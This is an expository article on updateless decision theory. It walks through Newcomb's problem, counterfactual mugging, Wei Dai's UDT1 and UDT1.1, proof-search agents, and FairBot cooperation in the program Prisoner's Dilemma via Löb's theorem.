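# How updateless decision theory agents reason about logical implications between programs

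## The agent as a program inside the environment program

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice for agents that are computer programs or can usefully be described as programs. Wei Dai set out the idea, before it had that name, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dai pictured the world as a program and the agent as a subroutine, a piece of code that the larger program runs whenever it needs a decision. Most theories of choice instead picture an agent who stands outside the world and acts on it. In Dai's picture, each output the agent program might return has logical consequences for how the larger program runs, and the agent should return the output whose consequences it prefers.

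It is hard to say what would follow from each possible output, because a deterministic program has exactly one output on a given input. The agent will never return any of the other outputs it considers, so supposing that it returns one of them means supposing something mathematically false. Much of the work on the theory since 2009 concerns how an agent could reason sensibly from such suppositions. Two stories explain why anyone would want an agent to do this.

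### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first story, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, tell it roughly as follows. A woman finds a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a record of being right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only box B.

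With a 99 percent accurate predictor, people who take only box B average $990,000, and people who take both boxes average $11,000. Those who take both are easy to predict, so they nearly always find box B empty. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, still recommends taking both. The predictor has already left, so the choice can't change whether the million is in box B, and either way both boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone.

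Defenders of two-boxing usually reply that the problem rewards irrational people, and that a rational person shouldn't envy them. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that taking both boxes is rational even when both are transparent, because it guarantees an extra $1,000, although most people who do so leave with only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, not to how they reason, so an agent of any kind can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Updateless decision theory also recommends taking one box.

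Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, devised the second story in *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009). A being called Omega, who is perfectly honest and can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, which swaps Nesov's heads and tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega explains all of this and asks for the money.

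Paying now seems absurd. The coin has landed, the $10,000 is out of reach, and the two will never meet again. Nor did the agent get any chance to sign a contract beforehand, because it heard about the game only after the toss. Yet from the point of view before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and being disposed to refuse is worth nothing. In Newcomb's problem the agent at least doesn't know what is in box B. Here it knows that it is on the losing side, and an updateless agent pays anyway.

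### A prediction as a second run of the same program

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor in both stories builds a representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and bases its prediction on that. If the agent is deterministic and the representation is perfect, the two always give the same answer. The agent program can then be treated as running twice, once when the predictor makes its prediction and once when the agent faces the boxes.

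The second run may need to reproduce only part of a person's reasoning. Nate Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, imagines a weaker predictor, Omicron, who can't work out what someone will draw but can easily work out whether they will take one box. Omicron runs only the person's decision procedure for that one simple problem in the past. In counterfactual mugging, when the coin lands tails, Omega has to find out what the agent program returns on the input "heads", which the agent itself never receives on that branch.

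The agent's choice does not cause the earlier prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, although neither calculator affects the other. A predictor that errs one time in a hundred is like a calculator with an occasional circuit fault, whose output still correlates with the other's, but less strongly.

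The match between the two calculators' outputs can't be explained just by a common physical cause, such as people having built both to do arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives the example of one calculator on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Suppose you know the exact physical state in which each one starts, but you haven't done the multiplication. By the standard rules for causal diagrams, once you know everything upstream of two events, and nothing downstream of both, learning about one should tell you nothing more about the other. Yet if someone tells you that the Mars display reads 56,088, you conclude that the Venus display reads the same, because both displays depend on the product of the two numbers, which you didn't know.

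This kind of link also differs from plain correlation. In an old thought experiment, a lesion makes people love smoking and separately gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, but the lesion contains no model of anyone's decision, and a smoker who had refrained would still have had the lesion. So Yudkowsky and Soares think it is consistent to smoke in that case and to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

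### Constant programs

With the predictor reduced to a second run, the whole of Newcomb's problem fits into a few lines of code. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote it as an environment program, world(), that calls an agent program, agent(), in two places. In a slightly different layout:

```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
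    if agent() == 2:
        return box_a + box_b
    return box_b
```

The output 1 stands for taking box B alone and 2 for taking both. The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the choice. world() returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1, and 1,000 if it returns 2. The other two outcomes of the story, $1,001,000 and $0, require a mistaken prediction, so they can't occur here.

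Neither agent() nor world() takes any input, so the code of each program determines its only possible output. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov calls such programs constant. The usual notion of control is hard to apply to them because control normally involves a variable whose setting affects the outcome. world() has no such variable, since each call to agent() could be replaced with the full text of the agent program, leaving no adjustable part.

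Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which for him is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and he looks for the presses that score best. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to improve. She has no such function, only an environment that contains her, and her action is itself a fact about that environment. It isn't obvious what it means for her to pick an action that is "better" than ones she never takes.

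Nesov first warns that an agent can't find everything its action affects by looking for its own code in the environment program. As Dai had pointed out, a choice has consequences for every program that calls a logically equivalent subroutine, even one with quite different code. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a different program, agent2(), which always computes the same output as agent(). An agent that scans the environment program for copies of its own code will find the call to agent() that makes the choice but miss the call to agent2() that makes the prediction. It will then treat the contents of box B as fixed and take both boxes. Writing the problem as a function world3(action), with the agent's action as an explicit parameter, makes this mistake more likely because the parameter draws attention to the choice and away from the prediction. Nesov recommends putting the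 agent's program back into the environment program, ignoring where it was inserted, and inferring all the dependencies from scratch.

His second step is to say what control amounts to when every output is already settled. The agent may have the code of world() in full and still not know what it returns. It can work out some facts about it, among them

- if agent() returns 1, then world() returns 1,000,000;
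- if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 1,000.

The agent usually can't infer beforehand which statements about its own output are true, but it settles this by deciding. When it returns 1, the premise of the first implication becomes true, so the conclusion is true too. The agent program controls the environment program in the sense that one can infer the environment's output from the agent's in this way. This control doesn't require anything to travel from one place to another. Nesov named it ambient control because the agent exerts it from every place in the environment whose behaviour one can infer from its decision.

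The agent that returns 1 also considers what would happen if agent() returned 2, but no possible world contains that program returning 2, just as none contains a different sum for 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of reasoning from impossible suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory. They regard it as a technical gap, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The analogy helps only partly, because the agent's own decision settles what agent() returns, while a mathematician's decisions don't usually settle a conjecture.

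### Implications and proofs

One way to make the reasoning exact is to read "if P then Q" as a material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. A conditional with a false premise is therefore true whatever its conclusion is, and logicians call such statements vacuously true. Suppose that agent() in fact returns 1. Then "if agent() returns 2, world() returns 1,000" is true, but so are the versions in which world() returns 0 or a billion. This reading is simple, but it plainly isn't what people mean by "if I had taken both boxes", and it can badly mislead an agent that reasons about its own behaviour.

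Because an implication can so easily be true here, an agent needs a stricter test than truth, and the first proposals used provability. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Papers in this literature often use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express claims about what a program returns.

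A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a sound system must be consistent but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

Consistency matters because a single contradiction lets a system prove everything. Suppose it has proved both P and not-P. From P it can derive "P or Q", where Q is any statement. From "P or Q" and not-P, it can then derive Q. For an agent that chooses by proofs, Q might be the claim that some foolish action earns a fortune.

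### What the agent doesn't know, and what it declines to learn

Nobody can deduce how Omega's coin will land before the toss. This uncertainty is empirical, and only observation can remove it. The definition of pi already determines whether its trillionth digit is even, so someone who doesn't know lacks only the time or computing power to find out. Yudkowsky describes this second kind, logical uncertainty, as uncertainty about the unknown output of a known computation. Alexei, in Demski and Garrabrant's story, has no logical uncertainty. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of presses would do in any given game. An agent that has the source code of world() is in the opposite position, because all of its uncertainty about world() is logical.

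A Bayesian agent that sees a coin land heads discards the possibilities in which it landed tails, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and then picks the best action. An updateless agent keeps the probabilities it had before it saw anything and uses them to pick the best policy, a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs. It uses the observation only to look up which part of the policy to carry out.

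Yudkowsky notes in *Updateless decision theories* that the two methods recommend the same action in most everyday problems. They recommend different actions in counterfactual mugging. After seeing heads, the Bayesian agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay. The updateless agent pays because the policy "pay on heads" has an expected value of $4,950, while "refuse on heads" has an expected value of zero.

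An updateless agent's decision depends on the probabilities it started with, even after it has made observations. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability, before any observation, of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. The policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent that started with p at one half will refuse Omega even after meeting it. Another commenter thought it obviously wrong to use the old probabilities when better ones are available. The updateless reply is that No-mega's payment depends on what the agent would do on meeting Omega, so refusing has value in a situation the agent now knows it isn't in.

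Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the immediate ancestor of Dai's, doesn't go this far. Yudkowsky summarizes it as a rule to choose as though you controlled the output of the computation you implement, wherever that computation runs. An agent following this rule takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But a timeless agent still updates on what it sees, so Yudkowsky says the theory properly handles only problems where the payoff depends solely on what the agent does given the observation it actually received, which excludes Omega's offer. Days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky wrote that Dai and Nesov might have solved one of the open problems in his theory.

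## Wei Dai's decision procedure and its treatment of observations

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the procedure in only a few paragraphs. Dai asks readers to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, which has its own source code and a string of bits, X, that encodes all its memories and sensory data. S has to return an output string, Y. Telling S to run its own code to find Y would not help, because the question is what that code should be.

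### From input to output

The programmer gives S a list of environment programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function that ranks the ways they might run. An execution history is a full record of one program's run. The utility function assigns a number to each vector containing one execution history for every program on the list. In the short formal note *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister writes E for such a vector and U(E) for its utility.

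When S receives the input X, it goes through every output it could return. For each candidate Y it takes these steps:

1. Suppose that S returns Y on input X.
2. Estimate how probable each vector E is on that supposition. McAllister writes this probability M(X, Y, E). For any fixed X and Y, the probabilities sum to one.
3. Multiply each probability by the utility of its vector and add up the products.

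The sum is the expected utility of Y,

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over all vectors E,

and S returns the output for which it is highest. One reader of Dai's post asked how the choice of output could affect this sum at all, since the utilities depend only on the histories. It does so through M, which gives a separate probability distribution for each candidate output. M stands for the mathematical intuition module, Dai's name for a subroutine that estimates the logical consequences of each output by some unspecified method.

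Dai doesn't assume that the agent knows which program corresponds to its universe. If its preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, the utility function can take the form

U(E) = w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …,

where w1 is the probability of the environment program P1 and u1 measures how well P1 runs. Some preferences don't fit this form. An agent might want a certain event to happen in at least one of the programs, no matter which, and for such cases Dai keeps the general function over vectors.

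The procedure has probabilities in two places. The weights w1, w2 and so on represent uncertainty about which environment program is the right one. They are part of the utility function, and the programmer fixes them before S receives any input. The module's probabilities represent logical uncertainty about what the listed programs do when they run. The input X determines only which calls to S the supposition in step 1 is about. "Updateless" here means only that X never changes a weight.

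### Consequences the agent can trace and consequences it must infer

Suppose an environment program contains a line that calls S on the input X. If S returns Y, the program receives Y at that line, and one can trace its effects through the rest of the run. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y.

Logical consequences are a wider class, because they include effects on programs that never call S. One example is the predictor that runs agent2() instead of agent(), where the two subroutines always return the same output. Dai also allows for looser relations. A subroutine S′ might always return the first bit of S's output. Every program that calls S′ is then affected by whether S returns 1011 or 0011, but not by whether it returns 1011 or 1000. Another S′ might match S on only some inputs.

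The agent can't find all this out by running the environment program, because that program calls S, which would run the environment program again, and so on without end. The agent also can't have a foolproof test for subroutines that match S. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property, and agreeing with S on all inputs is such a property.

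A commenter on Dai's post proposed a way around both difficulties. The environment program would consult predictions only through specially marked calls to an oracle. The agent would replace those calls with each of its possible choices in turn, run the program, and pick the choice with the best result. Dai replied that whoever writes the problem in this form may already have done most of the agent's work, and asked how an agent that met Omega in real life would know to model the situation that way. Dai held that an agent has to reason about other programs by methods that sometimes give wrong answers, so it needs some way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

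Dai assumed that S has a module that does this. McAllister points out that the formal definition doesn't specify whether the module can read the environment programs' source code. The module only needs to know enough about those programs to give each possible history a probability under each output. Later researchers tried to build the module, some by searching for proofs and others by assigning probabilities to logical statements. But one can work through several problems without knowing how it works.

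### Counterfactual mugging in code

Dai modelled Omega's offer with an environment program that takes the result of the coin toss as its argument. Slightly condensed, it reads:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "give":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and Omega_Predict(S, "heads") == "give":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
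```

P("heads") and P("tails") count as two environment programs, each with a weight of 0.5, and utility equals the final balance in dollars. S receives the input "heads" and must choose whether to give or refuse.

In P("heads"), the agent ends with nothing if it gives and with $100 if it refuses. P("tails") does not call S for a decision. Its result depends on Omega_Predict, a function whose code Dai omits and whose accuracy the agent has to estimate. Let q1 be the probability that Omega_Predict returns "give" supposing that S("heads") returns "give", and let q0 be that probability supposing that S("heads") refuses.

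| Output of S("heads") | Balance after P("heads") | Expected balance after P("tails") | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| give | 0 | 100 + 10,000 q1 | 50 + 5,000 q1 |
| refuse | 100 | 100 + 10,000 q0 | 100 + 5,000 q0 |

Giving is better when 5,000 (q1 − q0) is greater than 50, that is, when q1 exceeds q0 by more than 0.01. With a perfect predictor, q1 is 1 and q0 is 0, so giving is better by $4,950, as before.

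The module only has to supply this difference. How often Omega predicts giving overall doesn't matter. If Omega paid nine agents in ten at random, q1 and q0 would both be 0.9 and the agent would refuse. Omega also doesn't have to be especially good at predicting. If its prediction is right 51 percent of the time whichever way the agent decides, q1 is 0.51 and q0 is 0.49, so giving has an expected value of $2,600 and refusing $2,550.

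The agent can make the wrong choice if the module misjudges how the prediction depends on the decision. Suppose that Omega_Predict is perfectly accurate but its code is so tangled that the module finds no connection between it and S. The module will then give q1 and q0 the same value, and the agent will refuse to pay and forgo the $10,000 on tails.

An agent that updated on the coin would refuse even with a perfect module, because it would give no weight to P("tails"), the only run in which the prediction matters.

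### Learning from an urn without updating

Dai used an urn example to answer the worry that an agent that never changes its probabilities could never learn anything. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, S receives the colours drawn so far as its input and states the probability p that the next ball is red. Its score changes by log2(p) if the ball is red and by log2(1 − p) if it is white. These logarithms are never positive, so the best possible score on a draw is zero, and a confident wrong prediction lowers the score sharply.

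The ten balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Dai's environment program takes a number that encodes one of these orders, and S's goal is the highest average score over all of them. Suppose the first ball is red. S then receives the history "red" and has to choose a prediction p. A Bayesian would discard every order that starts with a white ball, rescale the probabilities of the rest, and conclude that four of the nine remaining balls are red.

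An updateless agent keeps all the orders. In half of them the first ball is white, so S never receives the input "red", and changing p has no effect on the score. In the other half, the second ball is red in four cases out of nine. The part of the average score that depends on p is therefore

½ × [4/9 × log2(p) + 5/9 × log2(1 − p)],

which is highest when p = 4/9. The Bayesian would have dropped the factor of ½ by rescaling, but multiplying the whole expression by a constant doesn't move its maximum. The two agents make the same prediction, and the same argument works for every other history.

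In Dai's sample run, the colours came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The agent's predicted probabilities of red were 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5, 1/4 and then zero three times, for a total score of about −7.98. An agent that ignored the history and answered 1/2 every time would have scored −10. The agent that uses the history scores about −7.98 whatever the order, because the probabilities it gives to the colours that actually appear always multiply to 1/252, where 252 is the number of ways to arrange five red and five white balls in a row.

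Dai treats Bayesian updating as a shortcut that is safe under two conditions. The agent may leave an environment program out of its calculation if the program never calls the agent on the input the agent has received, and if the program's run is logically independent of the agent's output on that input. Both conditions hold for the orders that start with a white ball. In counterfactual mugging the second condition fails, because the prediction makes the result of P("tails") depend on what S returns on "heads".

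Yudkowsky described a stranger consequence in the comments on Dai's post. Someone tosses a coin. On tails, you wake up in a red room. On heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and an astronomically large number of copies wake up in green ones. If you treat yourself as a randomly chosen copy, waking up in a red room is overwhelming evidence for tails, because nearly every copy sees green on heads. But an updateless agent deciding how to bet in a red room considers one call with the input "red" on heads and one on tails, and gives each a weight of one half. It therefore bets as if tails had a probability of 50 percent. Yudkowsky called this a huge bullet to bite and said it wasn't clear how to interpret such behaviour in terms of beliefs.

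*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the attitude behind UDT in terms of copies of an agent. An agent that can't yet tell which of several situations it is in can act as though it were in all of them at once. But Dai's original procedure can fail once the copies receive different inputs.

### Two numbered copies

In February 2010 Dai published a problem that the procedure gets wrong. Omega copies an agent and gives each copy a number, 1 or 2. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

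The procedure requires the copy that receives the input 1 to work out what S(1) = A would imply about S(2). If it implies that S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, so the copies will match and get nothing whichever output this copy chooses. This can't be right, because nothing forces the copies to match. If S(1) = A instead implies that S(2) = B, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Either output then seems to earn $10, so the agent is indifferent and might as well pick A. But the copy that receives 2 runs the same code, so it reasons the same way and also picks A, and they get nothing. If each copy had tossed a coin instead, they would have had an even chance of getting the money.

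The mistake comes from choosing an output for one input at a time. Dai had often described the procedure as though it chose a whole function from inputs to outputs. In the urn example, Dai suggested that S could generate random functions from histories to predictions and look for one with a high average score. But the formal definition only picks an output for the input that has arrived. In a comment on *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024), Dai quoted the explanation given in 2010, that the separate choices had seemed bound to produce the best overall function because the procedure accounts for logical correlations between the agent's instances.

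In the urn problem, improving each prediction separately also gives the best function, because the total score is a sum in which each term depends on the prediction for a single history. The two copies' payoff can't be split up this way because it depends on the combination of their outputs.

Dai's repair, now called UDT1.1 to distinguish it from the original UDT1, is to choose the policy first. S puts its input aside, evaluates every policy, picks the best one and only then looks up what that policy assigns to its input. In McAllister's notation the module takes a policy f instead of an input and an output, and the expected utility becomes

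EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all vectors E.

When S receives an input X, it returns f*(X), where f* is the policy with the highest expected utility. S can calculate f* before any input arrives, and if it stores the result, it never has to calculate f* again.

The two copies have four policies to compare:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total paid to the two copies |
|---|---|---|
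| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |

The last two policies are still tied, and S has to break the tie by some fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Both copies make the same comparison and apply the same rule, so they choose the same policy, say A on 1 and B on 2. The copy with the number 1 returns A, the other returns B, and both get paid. Running identical code led the copies to the same output under UDT1, but under UDT1.1 it leads them to the same policy, which can assign them different outputs.

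Readers of Dai's counterexample disputed whether UDT1 needed the repair. UDT1 can succeed with a module that assumes, on input 1, that the other copy returns B, and on input 2, that the other copy returns A. The first copy then expects $10 from A and nothing from B, the second expects the reverse, and they choose differently. But whoever writes this module has already solved the problem and put the answer into it. The module is supposed to be a general method for working out consequences from the environment program, and nothing in the problem statement would let it infer that the other copy will choose B.

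Even a module that correctly predicts the other copy wouldn't always be enough. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* treats the agent's instances in different situations as players in one large game, all with the same utility function. Such players can get stuck in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves that no player can improve by changing only its own move, even when a better combination exists. Suppose Omega pays the copies $10 each if both choose A, $1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. If each copy correctly predicts that the other will choose B, each does best to choose B as well, and they earn $1 each instead of $10. An agent that chooses between whole policies compares "A on both inputs" with "B on both inputs" and picks the first, so each copy earns $10.

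Comparing all the policies takes an enormous amount of computation. An agent that receives one of two possible observations at each of ten steps, and may have to act after any sequence of fewer than ten observations, has 1,023 situations to plan for. With two actions available in each, it has 2 to the power 1,023 policies to evaluate, a number with 308 digits. In general, the number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* argues that no shortcut can avoid this without restrictions on the environment, because for any policy there is a possible environment program that rewards exactly that policy and punishes every other. It also objects that UDT1.1 avoids learning about its environment only because someone has put a vast amount of information about it into the problem from the start.

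UDT1.1 solves the two-copies problem only when the participants share their code and preferences. Two different programs might break the tie differently, one returning A for 1 and B for 2, the other returning B for 1 and A for 2. If the first program receives 1 and the second receives 2, both return A. Dai concluded that agents with different code and preferences may be unable to reach a good and fair outcome by reasoning about logical correlations alone.

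Later accounts generally treat the choice of a policy as part of the theory. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes UDT1 as iterating over actions and UDT1.1 as iterating over policies. It adds that Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory doesn't include Dai's fix.

### What Dai left open

In the code for counterfactual mugging, the agent's money is a variable called balance, so it is obvious what the agent wants. People care about the physical universe, and a program that computed the universe from its physical laws would have no such variable. Someone would have to specify which patterns in the program's execution history count as a person, or as that person having money. Dai supposed that one could translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about the execution of such a program, and listed doing this faithfully as a major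 open problem. If the translation is wrong, S will maximize a utility function that doesn't match what people want.

Dai made the problem harder by choosing a very broad setting for the theory. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure also exists physically. Dai thought that a general decision theory should allow for this by default, since nobody can rule it out and people might care about mathematical structures directly. The agent would then need preferences over all of mathematics, perhaps as a utility function over sentences of set theory, and would try to "optimize" the parts of mathematics that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about. When a commenter asked why Dai didn't stay with simple finite models, Dai answered that the example was meant to show how much work remained.

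The other open problem is the module. When Yudkowsky credited Dai with a reflectively consistent decision algorithm, one that an agent using it would not want to replace, Dai declined the credit because the proposal had "huge gaps that need to be filled". Dai had little idea how to handle logical uncertainty systematically. Even the rule of maximizing expected utility was a placeholder, since nobody had shown that it is the right way to treat uncertainty about mathematics.

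## Finding implications by searching for proofs

Dai's mathematical intuition module was a placeholder. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev put something definite in its place, a search for proofs. The agent has the source code of both agent() and world(), and the number that world() returns measures how good the outcome is. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It goes through all the proofs in its formal system up to a fixed maximum length and notes every one that ends in a statement of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U".
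2. It picks the implication with the largest U.
3. It returns the A in that implication.

If the search finds no such implication, the agent can return a default action. The agent checks finitely many proofs and never runs world() or calls itself, so it always finishes.

For the version of Newcomb's problem coded earlier, the agent needs only two short proofs, one that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and one that returning 2 yields 1,000. Both can be derived by following the supposed output through world(), without examining the code of agent(). The search finds both proofs, and the agent returns 1.

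### Why the false premises do no harm

The agent never returns 2, so every implication with the premise "agent() returns 2" is true, including the one that says taking both boxes earns a billion dollars. If the formal system is sound, the search won't find a proof of that implication, because the agent would act on the proof and return 2. The premise would then be true, and the system would have proved that world() returns a billion, which is false.

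A commenter on the post gave a full argument for this, assuming that the formal system is sound and that the length limit leaves room for a few extra lines after the relevant proofs. Let x be the action the agent returns and y the other action, and let Ux and Uy be the largest payoffs the search proves for x and y, respectively.

- The agent returned x, so Ux is at least as large as Uy.
- The premise "agent() returns x" is true, so every implication proved about x has a true conclusion. Since world() returns only one number, the search can prove only one payoff for x.
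- Suppose the search proved two different payoffs for y. The system could then derive that agent() doesn't return y, and from that it could derive any payoff for y, including one larger than Ux. That contradicts the first step.

So the search proves at most one payoff for each action. In Newcomb's problem it finds proofs of 1,000,000 and 1,000, which means no other payoff for either action can be proved within the limit, and the agent returns 1. An agent that searches less thoroughly, for example by stopping at the first payoff it proves for each action, lacks this guarantee and may act on a misleading proof.

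The proofs matter here because an implication can be true and still mislead the agent. Another commenter described a world() that returns 1,000 if agent() returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent relies on a malicious probability function instead of a proof search. The function assigns 99 percent probability each to "if agent() returns 1, world() returns 1" and "if agent() returns 2, world() returns 5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because its premise is false, so a test that penalizes the function for assigning high probability to false statements would not penalize it here.

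The agent can't use this correctness argument in its own reasoning. To prove that it will return 1, it would have to prove that its search won't also find a proof of a higher payoff for returning 2, which it can rule out only if its formal system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An outsider could still prove what the agent returns by writing out its whole run, but that proof might exceed the agent's length limit.

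This ignorance is useful. One reader of the post suggested adding the agent's goal to its axioms: if one action implies a higher payoff than another, the agent doesn't return the other. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could then prove that it doesn't return 2. It follows vacuously that if agent() returns 2, world() returns a billion. The agent could then use the axiom again to prove that it doesn't return 1 either. Since it must return 1 or 2, the system is inconsistent. The rule for choosing must therefore stay outside the system in which the agent looks for proofs, unless the agent reasons about other programs substituted for itself.

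### Copies that the code doesn't mark

The Newcomb code doesn't really need a proof search. An agent could replace every call to agent() with the number 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and pick the number that gives the better result. Slepnev admitted that proofs add little when all the calls are explicit. They help when the environment program contains a copy of the agent that doesn't look like one.

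The predictor's agent2(), described earlier, is such a copy. Substituting numbers for agent() leaves calls to agent2() unchanged, but the proof search can prove that the two programs return the same value, and it then proves the same two payoffs as before. Nesov pointed out that the environment program doesn't have to call the agent program at all. It might call agent1() for the prediction and agent2() for the choice, while the agent knows itself as agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three return the same value, it finds the same implications and takes one box.

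This requires a proof of equivalence that fits within the length limit and an environment program that responds only to what the agent returns. If world() can read the agent's source code or count the steps it takes, it can penalize any particular agent, so no agent does well in every such world.

The search is also far too slow to run. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, and most interesting proofs are longer. Slepnev called the algorithm completely impractical and thought an agent that accepted proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory, might be more realistic.

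### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In Newcomb's problem only one party has a goal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are two, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
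|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by one unit and lowers the other player's payoff by two. According to standard game theory, both will defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

Suppose both players run Slepnev's agent program, and world() calls agent() once for each player and returns the first player's payoff. Both players make the same choice, so world() returns 2 if agent() returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect". Both implications have short proofs, so both copies cooperate. The agent doesn't compare the payoffs of 3 and 0, because they require one program to return two different values.

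People who write their programs separately can't count on this, and game theorists have studied what they could do if each program could read the other's source code. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee analysed this version of the game in the 1980s. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, even if the programs' actions are not an equilibrium of the original game.

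The early papers all found the same cooperative program, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who replaces one of them with anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. But CliqueBot also defects against a version of itself with one extra space or comment in the code.

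### Löb's theorem and cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If its formal system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it never gets the payoff of 0.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only after proving that the other does, so it seems that neither can go first and both will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof that they cooperate to an unpublished draft by Slepnev.

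The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the statement "Peano arithmetic has a proof of P", which Peano arithmetic can itself express. Löb's theorem is then:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then Peano arithmetic proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove this formula only for statements it can prove anyway, though one would expect a good system to prove it for any statement. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. A system that proved "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, it is true" would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if it were false. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction.

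Löb's proof uses a self-referring sentence L, which Peano arithmetic can show to be equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". Assume that Peano arithmetic proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then "if L has a proof, then P" has one too, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L has a proof, the system can also prove that it has one. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of P.
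3. So if L has a proof, P has a proof, and by the assumption P is true.
4. Step 3 has established "if L has a proof, then P", which is equivalent to L. The system has therefore proved L.
5. L has a proof, so by step 3, P is true.

To apply this to two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Their code guarantees that □A → B and □B → A, since each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does. Suppose "A and B" has a proof. Then A and B each have a proof, so both programs cooperate, which makes "A and B" true. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, it also proves "A and B". Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

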